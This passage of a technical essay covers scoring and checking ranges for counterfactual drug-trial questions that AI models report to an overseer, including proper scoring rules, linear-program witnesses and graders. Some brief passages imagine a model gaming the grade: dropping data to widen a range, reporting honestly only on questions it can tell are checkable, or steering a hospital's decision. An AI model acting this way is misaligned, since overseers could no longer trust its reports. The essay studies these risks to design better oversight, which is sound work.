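1. A forecaster who believes P must do at least as well by reporting P as by reporting p alone. This has to hold under every member of P, including p, so E(P; p) ≤ E({p}; p).
2. A forecaster who believes exactly p must do at least as well by reporting p as by reporting P, so E({p}; p) ≤ E(P; p).
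3. The two expected penalties are therefore equal.

Let P be the set of all distributions. A forecaster who knows that the chance of recovery is exactly 0.6 expects the same penalty whether she reports 0.6 or says that she has no idea, so no rule can be strictly proper.

To see that the score is constant, suppose someone really has no idea. Reporting "no idea" must then do at least as well for her as any other report under every distribution, including those that make one outcome certain. Its penalty is therefore never higher than another report's, whatever the outcome. Step 3 also implies that the two reports have equal expected penalties under any distribution in the other report, so their penalties must be equal at every outcome that the other report treats as possible.

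Singh and colleagues omit one small exception from their statement of the theorem. A proper rule may add a penalty when something happens that the forecaster had reported as impossible, but it still can't reward her for making a more informative claim.

### Ways around the theorems

Each published reply to these results drops one of their conditions. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop strictness, arguing that a rational person must regard her own belief as rational but needn't regard every other belief as irrational. They then prove that, under some plausible conditions on how to measure accuracy, any continuous measure must give an interval exactly the same score as some number inside it.

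One such measure scores an interval by its midpoint, so "0 to 1" and "0.5" always get the same score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler acknowledge that this makes it useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what somebody believes. They don't think this counts against sets as a model of belief, because they think an interval's width reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. Someone who has tossed a coin dozens of times and found it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen the coin, even if "one half" is equally accurate for both. An overseer who wants to know how much the data leave undetermined needs the interval's width, which a midpoint score ignores.

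Seidenfeld and colleagues instead drop the requirement that a score be a single number and use one penalty for each end of the interval. For a reported lower end r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the patient recovers and 1 + r² if not, so the expected penalty at probability p is 1 − 2pr + r². This is highest at the lowest probability in the forecaster's set. If she judges each report by its worst case, her best choice of r is that lowest probability. A mirror-image penalty makes the highest probability in her set the best choice for the upper end.

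Adding the two penalties together undoes the effect. A forecaster who honestly reports "0 to 1" then gets a total penalty of 2 whatever happens, while reporting "0.5" gives 1.5. The worst case for one penalty is the best case for the other, so they offset each other. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore keep the penalties as an ordered pair and use the second only to break ties in the first. This rule is strictly proper for forecasters who judge reports by their worst case, whether they consider all reports or only those that are optimal under at least one probability in their set.

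A score that is an ordered pair is awkward for training AI models. Konek points out in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023) that standard methods for training neural networks need a score that is a single number and changes smoothly. He proposes scores that add up two kinds of error made by someone who bets according to the forecast, bad bets and missed gains. For example, suppose a ticket pays 1 if the patient recovers. Someone who believes "0.2 to 0.6" would buy it at any price up to 0.2, sell it at any price from 0.6, and do neither in between. If the patient recovers, every sale below 1 was a bad bet, and every purchase they declined at a price between 0.2 and 1 was a missed gain. A wider interval leads to fewer bad bets and more missed gains, and the designer decides how heavily each kind of error counts.

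Konek accepts that these scores give forecasters a reason to report something slightly different from what they believe, and he thinks this is sometimes useful. An expert who is too afraid of being wrong may report a very wide interval, and a score that pushes her to narrow it could draw out useful information. The rules in Konek's earlier *IP Scoring Rules* (2019) also depend on a choice, which Singh and colleagues describe as how much weight to give the best case relative to the worst. Such choices suit an overseer who wants advice for a decision. They suit her less if she wants to know which answers a trial's data allow, because the data, not her settings, should then determine the width of the range.

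*Scoring rules and calibration for imprecise probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) derives a scoring rule by assuming that the person who uses the forecast prepares for the worst case. According to Singh and colleagues, this rule is proper but not strictly proper. They also report that good scores and good calibration (agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies) go together for single probabilities but can conflict for sets.

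### A rule with a lottery

Singh and colleagues also involve the user, and they get a strictly proper rule by adding a lottery. The rule is easiest to follow in the case they simulate, with a single event and a forecaster who believes its probability is 0.4 to 0.6.

Suppose first that the overseer announces that she will act on the midpoint of the reported interval, and that the forecaster will pay the Brier penalty for that midpoint. The honest report is then as good as any other, but it ties with "0.5", "0 to 1" and every other interval centred on 0.5. The lottery breaks these ties:

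1. The overseer announces that she will draw a number λ at random between 0 and 1, but only after she has received the report.
2. The forecaster reports an interval from a to b.
3. The overseer draws λ and acts on the probability that lies that fraction of the way from a to b. For "0.4 to 0.6" and λ = 0.25, this is 0.45.
4. The patient recovers or doesn't, and the forecaster pays the Brier penalty for that probability.

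To compare reports, the forecaster applies each possible λ to her own belief as well as to the report. At λ = 0.25, she computes her expected penalty as if the chance of recovery were 0.45. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, a report minimises that penalty only if it also gives 0.45 at that draw. Only her honest report, "0.4 to 0.6", matches her belief in this way at every draw. Its expected penalty, averaged over the draws, is about 0.2467, slightly less than the 0.25 for "0.5".

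The result depends on her using the overseer's random number to settle her own uncertainty, even though the patient's recovery is independent of the draw. If half of such patients recover, the penalties she actually receives will average 0.2533 for "0.4 to 0.6" and 0.25 for "0.5". More generally, when λ is drawn uniformly, reporting an interval of width w adds w²/12 to the average penalty, compared with reporting its midpoint.

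This is a serious problem for developers who want to train models with the rule, because ordinary training adjusts a model according to the rewards it actually receives. A model trained on these penalties would learn to report the recovery rate as a single number, even though the same rule encourages a forecaster who reasons as Singh and colleagues assume to report an honest interval. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

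The last step of the lottery also requires an event that somebody eventually observes, and nobody can observe whether the drug makes the difference for a particular patient. The rule would work if the overseer instead asked whether the next patient who takes the drug will recover, but a large trial already gives a single probability for that, 60%, so there is no range to report.

### A set of beliefs and an identified set

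So far the set has represented a forecaster's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* introduces such sets as models of belief. Two people with the same data may honestly hold different sets.

Everyone who starts from the same trial and the same assumptions should get the same identified set, in this case 20% to 60%. A forecaster can hold a precise belief about the trial, such as recovery rates of exactly 60% and 40%, and still report a range for the share helped. The impossibility theorems above concern forecasters with imprecise beliefs, so they don't settle whether a score can elicit an identified set from a forecaster with precise ones.

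A different theorem bears on this. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, study quantities whose correct value is a set that depends on the distribution of the outcome. They distinguish two ways to elicit one:

- Selective elicitation asks for any one member of the set. All members must tie for the best expected score, and everything outside the set must do worse.
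- Exhaustive elicitation asks for the whole set, which must have a better expected score than any other set.

The median is an example of the selective kind. If half of a ward's patients stay for 2 days and half for 6, every number from 2 to 6 is a median. If a forecaster's penalty is the distance between her number and the length of stay of a randomly chosen patient, her expected penalty is 2 days for any number from 2 to 6 and more for any other number.

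But no score with finite expected values can elicit the whole set of medians. Under such a score, "2 to 6" would need a better expected value than "2" when exactly half of the patients stay for two days. Expected values change gradually, so "2 to 6" would still score better if that share rose very slightly above half, even though 2 would then be the only median.

Fissler and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. If a score can elicit single members of a set, and the sets for two distributions overlap, then the correct set for any mixture of the two must be the overlap. A tiny change in the distribution can therefore make the correct set jump to a smaller one, as it did for the median, and no score for whole sets can make the correct set the uniquely best report both before and after the jump. So a set-valued quantity may be elicitable member by member, as a whole, or in neither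 way, but not in both. The theorem requires that one distribution's set lies strictly inside another's, and that the forecaster may face mixtures of the two with very little weight on the one with the smaller set.

Medians and other quantiles are examples of the first case. The collection of all intervals that contain the outcome with at least a given probability is an example of the second. The shortest such intervals, which were also a problem for the interval score, are an example of the third.

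### Two trials and their mixture

The derivation below applies Fissler and colleagues' conditions to the counterfactual question in the drug trial, where the identified set falls under the third case. Fissler and colleagues do not apply the conditions to counterfactual questions themselves.

Two hospitals of equal size each run the trial, and each gives the drug to half of its patients. The formula for the share helped, max(0, p₁ − p₀) to min(p₁, 1 − p₀), gives these ranges:

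| Trial | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Range for the share helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50% | 30% | 20% to 50% |
| Hospital B | 70% | 50% | 20% to 50% |
| Both, with no record of the hospital | 60% | 40% | 20% to 60% |

In hospital A, the upper end is 50% because only half of the patients recover with the drug. In hospital B, it is 50% because only half fail to recover without it. In the pooled data, both figures are 60%, so the upper end rises to 60%. The range widens because the pooled data omit each patient's hospital, just as it widened earlier when the blood marker was left out.

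Suppose a score compares a reported range with one patient's record, which shows the treatment and whether the patient recovered. If the score elicits the whole range, "20% to 50%" must have a strictly better expected score than "20% to 60%" in both hospital A and hospital B. A random patient from the pooled data is equally likely to come from either hospital, so each range's expected score there is the average of its expected scores in the two hospitals. "20% to 50%" must therefore do better in the pooled data as well. But the correct range there is "20% to 60%", so no score of this kind can elicit the whole range.

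Asking for a single member of the range also fails. In each hospital, 30% lies inside the range and 55% lies outside, so 30% must have the better expected score in both hospitals, and therefore in the pooled data. But 30% and 55% both lie inside the pooled range, so selective elicitation requires them to have the same expected score there.

Only the upper end causes the problem. Overseers could elicit the lower end with an ordinary squared-error score, since it is the difference between two averages, or zero if that difference is negative. The argument also applies only to scores that are calculated for one patient at a time and then averaged. An overseer who has all the trial data can estimate the range herself and compare it with the report.

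### Scoring the recovery rates instead

The two recovery rates are elicitable even though the range isn't, so the overseer can ask for the rates and compute the range from them. The model reports a recovery rate r₁ for patients who take the drug and r₀ for those who don't. It receives a Brier penalty on r₁ for each patient who takes the drug and on r₀ for each patient who doesn't. As long as both groups contain patients, the honest pair of rates has the lowest expected penalty. If the model reports 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives a range of 20% to 60%.

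To narrow its range, a model must now misreport something the trial can check. It could report hospital A's rates, 0.5 and 0.3, to bring the upper end down to 50%. Each rate would be wrong by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the expected penalty per patient. Over 2,000 patients, that comes to about 20 points, and chance would typically shift this figure by only 4 or 5.

Scoring the rates works even though scoring the range doesn't, because the rates contain more information. The two hospitals have the same range but different rates, so a score for the rates can treat them differently.

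The method also works with richer data, such as the blood marker. The overseer would ask for the two recovery rates among carriers and the two among other patients, then compute the range of 40% to 60% from all four. In general, she elicits the whole distribution P of the observable data with a strictly proper scoring rule, then computes I(P, A) under assumptions she stated in advance.

Single forecasts of the two rates can give the wrong range when the model has to predict a trial that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the model thinks the results are equally likely to look like hospital A's or hospital B's. It is then certain that the range will be 20% to 50%. But its best single forecasts for the two rates are the averages, 60% and 40%, and the overseer would compute 20% to 60% from them. To avoid this, she should ask for a probability distribution over pairs of rates and score it against the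 results of the trial. She can then compute a separate range for each pair that the model considers likely.

If the overseer already has the trial's data, she can calculate the rates herself and doesn't need to score the model's reported rates. Scoring the rates is most useful when the model predicts results nobody has seen yet, or when it has read records that the overseer will only partly check.

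In all of these cases, the score applies only to P. Two models can both report rates of 60% and 40% and get the same score, even if only one assumes that the drug harms nobody. That model would conclude that the drug helps exactly 20% of people, while the other would conclude that it helps between 20% and 60%.

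## Checking a reported range against computed bounds

An overseer who has the data and the assumptions can compute the ends of the range and compare them with the model's report, even though nobody sees the counterfactual outcomes. The check takes the assumptions as given. For the drug trial, the calculation fits on a few lines.

### The drug trial as a linear program

Let a be the share of patients who recover either way, n the share who never recover, h the share whom the drug helps, and d the share whom it harms. The trial allows every combination of these shares that satisfies

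a + h = 0.6

a + d = 0.4

a + n + h + d = 1

with none of them negative. The smallest h among these combinations is the lower end of the range, and the largest is the upper end. Finding them is a linear program, because h and the left side of each equation are weighted sums of the unknowns.

A solver returns 0.2 and 0.6, but the overseer doesn't have to trust the solver. The two extreme populations described earlier show that the range can't be narrower:

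- a = 0.4, n = 0.4, h = 0.2, d = 0
- a = 0, n = 0, h = 0.6, d = 0.4

Both satisfy all three equations, so they are witness models for the two ends, and a valid range must contain 0.2 and 0.6.

The equations rule out any more extreme population. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h − d = 0.2, so h is at least 0.2. The first equation gives h = 0.6 − a, so h is at most 0.6.

These two arguments are solutions of a second linear program, called the dual, whose unknowns are weights on the equations. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results gives a new equation. If its left side can never exceed h, its right side is a lower bound on h. Weights of 1, −1 and 0 give h − d = 0.2, so h is at least 0.2. If the left side can never be smaller than h, the right side is an upper bound. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give a + h = 0.6, so h is at most 0.6.

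*Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two programs for a related problem. Any weights that pass the test give a valid bound, and the best weights give the sharp one. The test doesn't involve the recovery rates, so the same weights are valid for every trial of this design. If some population fits the data, the best weights and the best witness give the same number, by a standard theorem.

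A model can send a short proof along with its range, which the overseer can check by addition. The proof consists of two populations that reach the ends of the range and two sets of weights that show nothing lies outside it. If a model reports "0.2 to 0.5" when a population with 0.6 exists, it will find no weights that prove the upper end. If it reports "0.1 to 0.6", it can prove that nothing lies below 0.1, but it can't produce a population that reaches 0.1.

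### A grade from the errors at the two ends

An end of a reported range can be wrong in two ways. It falls short if it leaves out answers that the data allow, and it overshoots if it lets in answers that they exclude. A simple grade charges for both:

penalty = N × (total shortfall at the two ends) + W × (total overshoot at the two ends)

N is the charge for ranges that are too narrow and W the charge for ranges that are too wide. With N = 9 and W = 1, some possible reports on the drug trial get these penalties:

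| Report | Shortfall | Overshoot | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.22 to 0.58 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 alone | 0.40 | 0 | 3.60 |

Only the identified set gets a penalty of zero, for any positive N and W. The interval score failed on simulated worlds because the best report depended on how often each true share occurred. Under this penalty, the best report doesn't depend on those frequencies. The theorem of Fissler and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it concerns scores that compare a report with one patient's record, and this penalty compares the report with computed bounds.

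Both penalties are necessary. Without W, a model could avoid any penalty by always answering "0 to 1", and without N it could do so by giving a single number, such as "0.35", instead of a range.

The ratio of the penalties for being too narrow (N) and too wide (W) matters when the model's estimates of the ends are uncertain, for instance because the calculation is long. The model then minimizes its expected penalty by placing each end so that the chance of falling short is W/(N + W). If N is 9 and W is 1, this means padding the range until the chance of leaving something out is 10% at each end. If N and W are equal, the chance is 50%. A high N therefore encourages padding, and a high W encourages narrow ranges that often cut off a possible answer. N should be larger than W because a range that is too wide is only less informative, while one that is too narrow is wrong.

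Researchers have graded some models, though not language models, by the errors in the ends of their ranges. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested estimators that work on tables of data. In the part of their benchmark with yes-or-no variables, they compared the estimated ends with the known ends of the identified set. The estimators with the lowest errors used a pretrained network called TabPFN to predict the observable quantities and then applied an explicit procedure for the bounds. Their measure, root mean squared error, is the same whether an end falls short by 0.05 or overshoots by 0.05.

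### Data that the model leaves out

Suppose the hospital also has records of patients from the same population who decided for themselves whether to take the drug:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 45% | 5% |
| Did not take it | 25% | 25% |

Seventy percent of these patients recovered. The trial shows that 40% would have recovered if none of them had taken the drug, so at least 30% of them recovered only because they took it.

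The records also limit how many patients the drug can harm. Every harmed patient either took the drug and didn't recover, or didn't take it and recovered. These two cells of the table contain 5% and 25% of patients, so the drug harms at most 30%. The share helped is always 20 points higher than the share harmed, so the drug helps at most 50%.

Tian and Pearl's formulas cover all such arguments at once. Let r be the recovery rate in the records, and let s be the share of patients who either took the drug and recovered or did neither. Then

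max(0, p₁ − p₀, r − p₀, p₁ − r) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀, s, p₁ − p₀ + 1 − s).

Here r and s both happen to equal 0.7. The four lower terms are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, and the four upper terms are 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The range is 0.3 to 0.5.

The linear program now has eight unknowns, because each response type splits into patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. These two populations fit both the trial and the records and reach the two ends:

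| Response type | Lower end: took it | Lower end: did not | Upper end: took it | Upper end: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Never recover | 5% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Helped | 30% | 0% | 35% | 15% |
| Harmed | 0% | 10% | 5% | 25% |

A model that has both data sets but uses only the trial will report 20% to 60%, with correct witnesses and weights. Each data set adds equations to the program, so leaving one out can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. The omission may also serve a purpose, because the wider range still allows for a drug that harms nobody, while the combined data rule this out.

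The grade reveals the omission only if the overseer computes the ends of the range from everything the model had. She can't do this by computing a range for each data set and taking the overlap. The records alone allow 0% to 70% and the trial alone allows 20% to 60%, so the overlap is 20% to 60%, which is twice as wide as the range the two data sets allow together.

Leaving out the records would sometimes be harmless because, as Shu and Li explain, they add nothing if people's choices are unrelated to their response types. If these patients had decided by coin toss, 30% would have taken the drug and recovered, 20% would have taken it and not recovered, and the range would have stayed at 20% to 60%. But the overseer has to look at the records to know whether they change the range.

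### When one linear program is enough

A problem with more variables can require something harder than a linear program. Suppose the drug works only by lowering blood pressure, some hidden trait affects both who takes the drug and how their blood pressure responds, and unrelated luck affects who recovers. Because the trait and the luck are independent, the share of patients with a given combination of responses is the product of two unknown shares, which a linear program can't include.

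Bellot worked out when such products drop out. The theorem covers causal diagrams in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two of those causes. For these diagrams, a single linear program gives the sharp range for every data table without empty cells if and only if three tests succeed. One can check all three from the diagram and the question.

Whether a range can be certified as sharp can depend on the question, even when the diagram and the data stay the same. In a numerical example with the structure just described, the share of people who would have a good outcome under treatment lies between 47% and 57%, and Bellot's package partialid certifies this range as sharp. How many people the treatment helps depends on each person's outcome both with and without it. The products remain for this question, and partialid returns 0% to 52% without certifying it, though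 that range may also be sharp.

The autobounds package, based on work that Guilherme Duarte and colleagues published in 2024, handles these harder problems. It writes the problem as a polynomial program, which may contain products, and solves it by branch and bound. This method divides the possible models into regions, computes a limit that no model in a region can exceed, and discards regions that can't beat the best model found so far. Throughout the search, the user has both a witness and a proven limit. If she stops early, she gets a valid range and knows how far it could be from the sharp one.

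Bellot ran both packages on six small problems that a linear program or an exact formula can solve, and the ranges agreed. The new package took at most 14 milliseconds, while autobounds took between half a second and 25 seconds, the time limit. Bellot didn't compare them on problems that fail the tests, where the slower method is most useful. An overseer who wants a second opinion can also use Maringgele's open-source package, which runs autobounds, Tian and Pearl's formulas and several other methods through one interface.

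A grader has to know whether her computed range is sharp. If it is valid but too wide, a model that reports the correct range will appear to have given one that is too narrow and will receive the higher penalty. Training would then teach models to report ranges as wide as the grader's. This could easily happen with treatments and outcomes that take more than two values, for which Li and Pearl published formulas in 2024 that were valid but not sharp.

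The overseer can use the two numbers from branch and bound to grade fairly before the search is complete. Suppose the best witnesses so far reach 0.25 and 0.55, and the proven limits are 0.20 and 0.60. The overseer can apply a penalty of N if the report leaves out part of 0.25 to 0.55, a penalty of W if it goes beyond 0.20 to 0.60, and no penalty for ends in between. This rule never penalizes a correct answer, but the model can still choose freely within the two gaps.

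### Long formulas and large programs

Even a linear program can become too large to solve. A person's response type lists the outcome they would have under each treatment, so there are nⁿ types if the treatment and the outcome can each take n values. When trial data and records are both available, the classical program has nⁿ × n unknowns. That is 8 for yes-or-no variables, 15,625 for variables with five values and 100 billion for variables with ten.

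Shu and Li proved that a much smaller program gives the same range. This program has 40 unknowns for a question about outcomes under two of ten treatments. Their formulas give its solution directly, and when the variables are yes-or-no, the formulas reduce to those of Tian and Pearl.

No such shortcut exists for the average effect when the data come from an instrument, such as the irrigation subsidy. Boushehrian and colleagues proved that if a sharp formula takes the largest or smallest of a list of weighted sums, the list must grow exponentially with the number of outcome values. The theorem contradicts some earlier papers, which had suggested that clever use of the laws of probability could give short sharp formulas. A range computed from a short list therefore can't always be sharp when there are many outcome values.

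The overseer can check a single report without much work even when the formula for the bounds is long. The formula is long because it contains the best weights for every possible data table, while she needs only one set of weights for each end of the range. With a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no instrument and ten outcome values, the program has 400 unknowns and 40 equations, so each set has 40 weights and she can verify it by checking 400 inequalities. But the program becomes unmanageable if the instrument has many values. With twenty instead of two, it has about 100 million unknowns.

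Bounds are easy to compute for yes-or-no problems with an instrument, since partialid solved one in 14 milliseconds. Leban and colleagues' benchmark gives a zero to answers given as ranges. For tasks of this kind, it could instead grade them by how far each end of the range is from the computed bound.

### Learned bounds

Some researchers train neural networks to produce bounds when exact methods are slow or unavailable. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) generate random causal models. For each model, they draw a data table and compute the true answer to a question, then train a network to predict the answer from the table. Given a new table, the network returns a probability distribution over answers, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest answer with positive probability.

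This method resembles the simulated worlds that failed with the interval score, except that how often the simulator produces an answer affects only how much probability the answer gets, not whether it gets any. Bellot and Dhir proved that their simulator gives some probability to the region around every possible model whose variables take finitely many values. With enough data and a large enough network, the interval containing 100% of the probability therefore converges to the identified set.

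This works only at 100%. Bellot and Dhir also state that a credible set at any lower level, such as 90%, contains the whole identified set in 90% of large samples. That could be true of a credible set built for the two ends of the identified set, but Moon and Schorfheide's result implies that it isn't true of one built for the answer itself. A network of this type also tends to give every answer at least a tiny probability, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, which makes the simulator's frequencies matter again.

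The experiments cover only two yes-or-no variables, for which exact formulas exist. With 400 data points, the network's ranges and those of an older sampling method had the same average width, 0.63, but the network took 25 milliseconds and the sampling method took 1.5 seconds. With only 10 data points, the network's ranges were narrower than the sampling method's, at 0.70 compared with 0.92, and coverage was 99%.

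*IV-ICL* (2026), a similar method for instrumental variables, also trains a network on simulated models. According to the survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), the method takes its bounds from quantiles of the predicted distribution, and these bounds are more reliable than those from traditional methods and take much less time to compute. *IV-ICL* acknowledges that bounds taken this way are sensitive to the prior, which must be broad enough to span the identified set.

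In *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026) train a network to reproduce the data while pushing the causal effect as high or as low as possible. Pushing too hard worsens the fit to the data, but pushing too weakly makes the search for the extremes unstable, so they train at several strengths and extrapolate to a strength of zero. Their bounds were consistently closer to the exact ones than those of earlier general-purpose neural methods.

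None of these networks proves its bounds. A model that fits the data only approximately isn't a witness, because it may reach an answer that the exact data exclude. The developers also tested their networks mainly on problems with known bounds, where an overseer doesn't need the networks. She can use a learned bound to decide where to look for a witness, but if she penalizes an AI model for disagreeing with that bound, she trains it to copy the network's errors.

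### Sampling error and continuous outcomes

The calculations above treat the recovery rates as exact, but the rates have sampling error, so the computed ends of the range do too. Bellot's package doesn't account for this error unless the user asks for a confidence interval. In an example with 1,640 people, it computes a range for the share who would be employed if everyone received job training, assuming that training never causes anyone to be unemployed. The range is 64.1% to 86.6%, and the 95% confidence interval around it is 62.2% to 88.1%.

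The errors don't always cancel out over many trials. In the drug trial, the upper end is the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀, and the true value of both is 60%. With 1,000 patients in each group, each estimate is typically off by about 1.5 points, and the smaller estimate is 59.1% on average. The computed upper end is too low in about three trials out of four. In those trials, a model that reported the true range would be penalized for setting the upper end too high.

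The overseer can avoid this by grading the range and the margin for sampling error separately. The range should match the one she computes from the same table, with whatever sampling errors it contains, which takes only arithmetic. To test the margin, she can simulate many trials with known recovery rates and count how often the model's wider interval contains the whole identified set. Simulation works well here because the identified set depends only on the recovery rates, not on which population the programmer chose.

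Continuous outcomes are harder to handle because the program no longer has a finite list of unknowns. If the outcome is the number of days until recovery, for example, there are infinitely many response types. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes in its review of earlier methods that linear programs give sharp bounds for variables with finitely many values. Most methods that use extra variables, such as instruments, still require an outcome with a known minimum and maximum.

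The computed range can depend entirely on the limit assumed for the outcome. Suppose patients choose whether to take a drug, and we ask how many days it cuts from recovery on average. If recovery can take any length of time, the data exclude no answer. If nobody takes longer than 30 days, Manski's worst-case range is 30 days wide, and a 60-day limit makes it 60 days wide. The irrigation task in the benchmark of Leban and colleagues has the same problem, since the story gives no maximum erosion rate. For such tasks, the overseer must either supply a limit or accept "any number" as the correct range.

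Sorting the outcome into a few categories makes the program finite again, but it changes the question. The overseer could ask how many patients recover within a week only because of the drug and check the answer exactly, but she would learn little about patients who recover in 10 days instead of 20. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier neural method that handles continuous variables directly and has been proved to converge, but only if the causal relationships are sufficiently smooth.

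### From a plain question to a program

Somebody has to translate a question from ordinary language before a program can compute its bounds, and the same words can have more than one meaning. If "How many patients does the drug help?" refers to all patients, the trial and the records together give an answer of 30% to 50%. But a doctor may mean how many of the patients who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. In the two witness populations above, these are 30 and 35 out of every 45, so the answer is 67% to 78%. The two ranges don't overlap, so a grader who had one reading in mind would fail a model that answered the other correctly.

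*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how hard the translation is. It gave GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model, causal questions in plain language with real data sets. The model chose the right general strategy in 84% of cases but got every part of the specification right in only 30%. Those questions had single answers rather than ranges, and stronger models have appeared since. In the tests by Leban and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the realistic exam, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81%.

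An error in translating the question is dangerous because the witnesses and weights will still confirm the range if the model correctly solves the wrong formal question. The overseer has to compare the formal question with the original herself, since a linear program can't check whether they match. In training, she can avoid the problem by starting from a formal question and having someone put it into words, as Leban and colleagues do with their stories. She then knows what the question means, if the wording is faithful.

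### Whether the skill carries over

Computed bounds are available mainly for small problems with clearly defined variables. An overseer would want a model trained on these problems to also report honest ranges for questions she can't compute. No published study appears to train language models on identified sets, or even to grade their reports against them. A few studies come close. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses bounds on a counterfactual probability to diagnose why models fail at tasks, and *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) uses similar probabilities to assess how language models reason. Neither asks the models to report ranges.

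Some evidence comes from causal questions with single answers. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on fully specified causal models with ten yes-or-no variables. Each question was about what one observation implies about another variable, what an intervention would cause, or what would have happened otherwise. The researchers trained some models with reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding answers within 0.01 of the correct probability, and trained others to state the correct answer without reasoning first.

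For models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement worked better when the test questions differed in kind from the training questions. But when Lu and colleagues trained and tested models on counterfactual questions, reinforcement worked worse at every model size. The smallest models, with 3 billion parameters, gained little from it on any kind of question, apparently because they initially reasoned too poorly to come across correct answers.

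*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on counterfactual questions about computer code improved models' answers to counterfactual questions in plain language, while training on worked examples didn't.

These results make it plausible that practice with computed ranges would help on somewhat larger or differently worded problems. They don't show that it would, because in both studies the model works out what follows from one complete description of the world. To find an identified set, it must consider every description that fits the data, including those that give an answer it rates as unlikely. An overseer could test for this transfer by training a model on yes-or-no problems and grading it on problems with three or four possible values, since she can compute the ends of the range for those too.

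Such a test would still cover only questions with computable answers. If a model can tell which questions the overseer can check, the grade gives it no reason to report the full range on the others. The overseer could make the two kinds harder to tell apart by including questions that look uncheckable but that she can check with additional data or a long computation.

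## What a correct range still leaves open

Suppose a model reports that the drug makes the difference for 20% to 60% of patients. The overseer has checked that this range is sharp and accepts the assumptions behind it. The model can still influence a hospital's decision about whether to use the drug.

### Acting on a range

Suppose treating everyone is worth the share of patients helped minus 0.35, the cost of the drug in the same units, and treating nobody is worth zero. This leaves out patients harmed by the drug, who are included later. Treating everyone is then worth 0.25 if the drug helps 60% of patients and minus 0.15 if it helps 20%.

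Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes three prominent rules for such choices:

- **Maximin** picks the option with the best worst case. Treatment could lose 0.15 and doing nothing loses nothing, so the hospital doesn't treat.
- **Minimax regret** looks at how far each option could fall short of the best available one. Treating falls short by at most 0.15, and not treating by as much as 0.25, so the hospital treats.
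- **Subjective expected welfare** averages over a probability distribution that the decision maker chooses. If she finds every value in the range equally likely, she expects the drug to help 40% and treats. If she thinks drugs seldom harm anyone, she expects a figure near 20% and doesn't.

Acting on the midpoint of the range, 40%, also leads to treatment. This adds no support for minimax regret, because the two rules always agree when there are two options and the value of each changes linearly with the unknown share. A model that told the hospital "most rules favour treatment" would be counting one rule twice.

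If the drug cost less than 0.2 or more than 0.6, the same option would be better at every value in the range, and the hospital wouldn't need a rule. At any cost in between, either recommendation is defensible. So if the hospital reads an honest range and then asks the model "Should we treat?", it gets another point report that nobody can refute. Manski accepts that no choice in this situation is provably optimal and claims only that some are "reasonable".

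The rules also give different answers on real data. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, returns to a study of boys in Utah convicted of offences before they turned 16. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of those boys committed no new offence within two years. Of the 89% whom judges did not confine, 41% committed none. If we assume nothing about how the boys would have behaved under the other sentence, between 3% and 92% would have stayed out of trouble had judges confined everyone, and between 36% and 47% had they confined nobody. Maximin therefore leads to confining nobody. Minimax regret leads to confining everyone, because the share staying out of trouble could then be at most 45 percentage points lower than under the alternative, compared with 55 points for confining nobody. The second figure is larger mainly because judges confined so few boys that the data can't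 rule out a very large benefit from confinement.

### Objections to each rule

Each rule has well-known critics, so a model can also find a respectable argument against whichever rule it dislikes.

Calculating expected welfare requires choosing a probability distribution. Manski notes that Bayesians have long struggled to say how to choose one and that no default has won general agreement. As with credible intervals, a larger trial would never correct a bad choice.

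The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. If the range were 34% to 90%, a hospital following maximin would still refuse the drug, giving up a possible gain of 0.55 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01.

Minimax regret also depends on extreme cases. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that critics often call the worst cases behind minimax results implausible. In the drug trial, the drug can help 60% of patients only if it harms the other 40%. If the hospital made the further assumption that such populations can be ruled out, and put the upper end at 45%, the largest regret from not treating would fall to 0.10 and the decision would flip.

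Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954, that an option nobody picks can change the choice between the others. Suppose the hospital could also fund a programme worth 0.35 minus the share of patients the drug helps. If the drug helps 20%, the programme gains 0.15 and treatment loses 0.15, so the largest regret from treating rises to 0.30. The largest regret from doing nothing is still 0.25, and the largest from funding the programme is 0.50. The hospital now does nothing, though it would have treated if the programme had not been on the list. A model that helps draw up the list of options can therefore influence the decision even after the hospital has settled on the rule.

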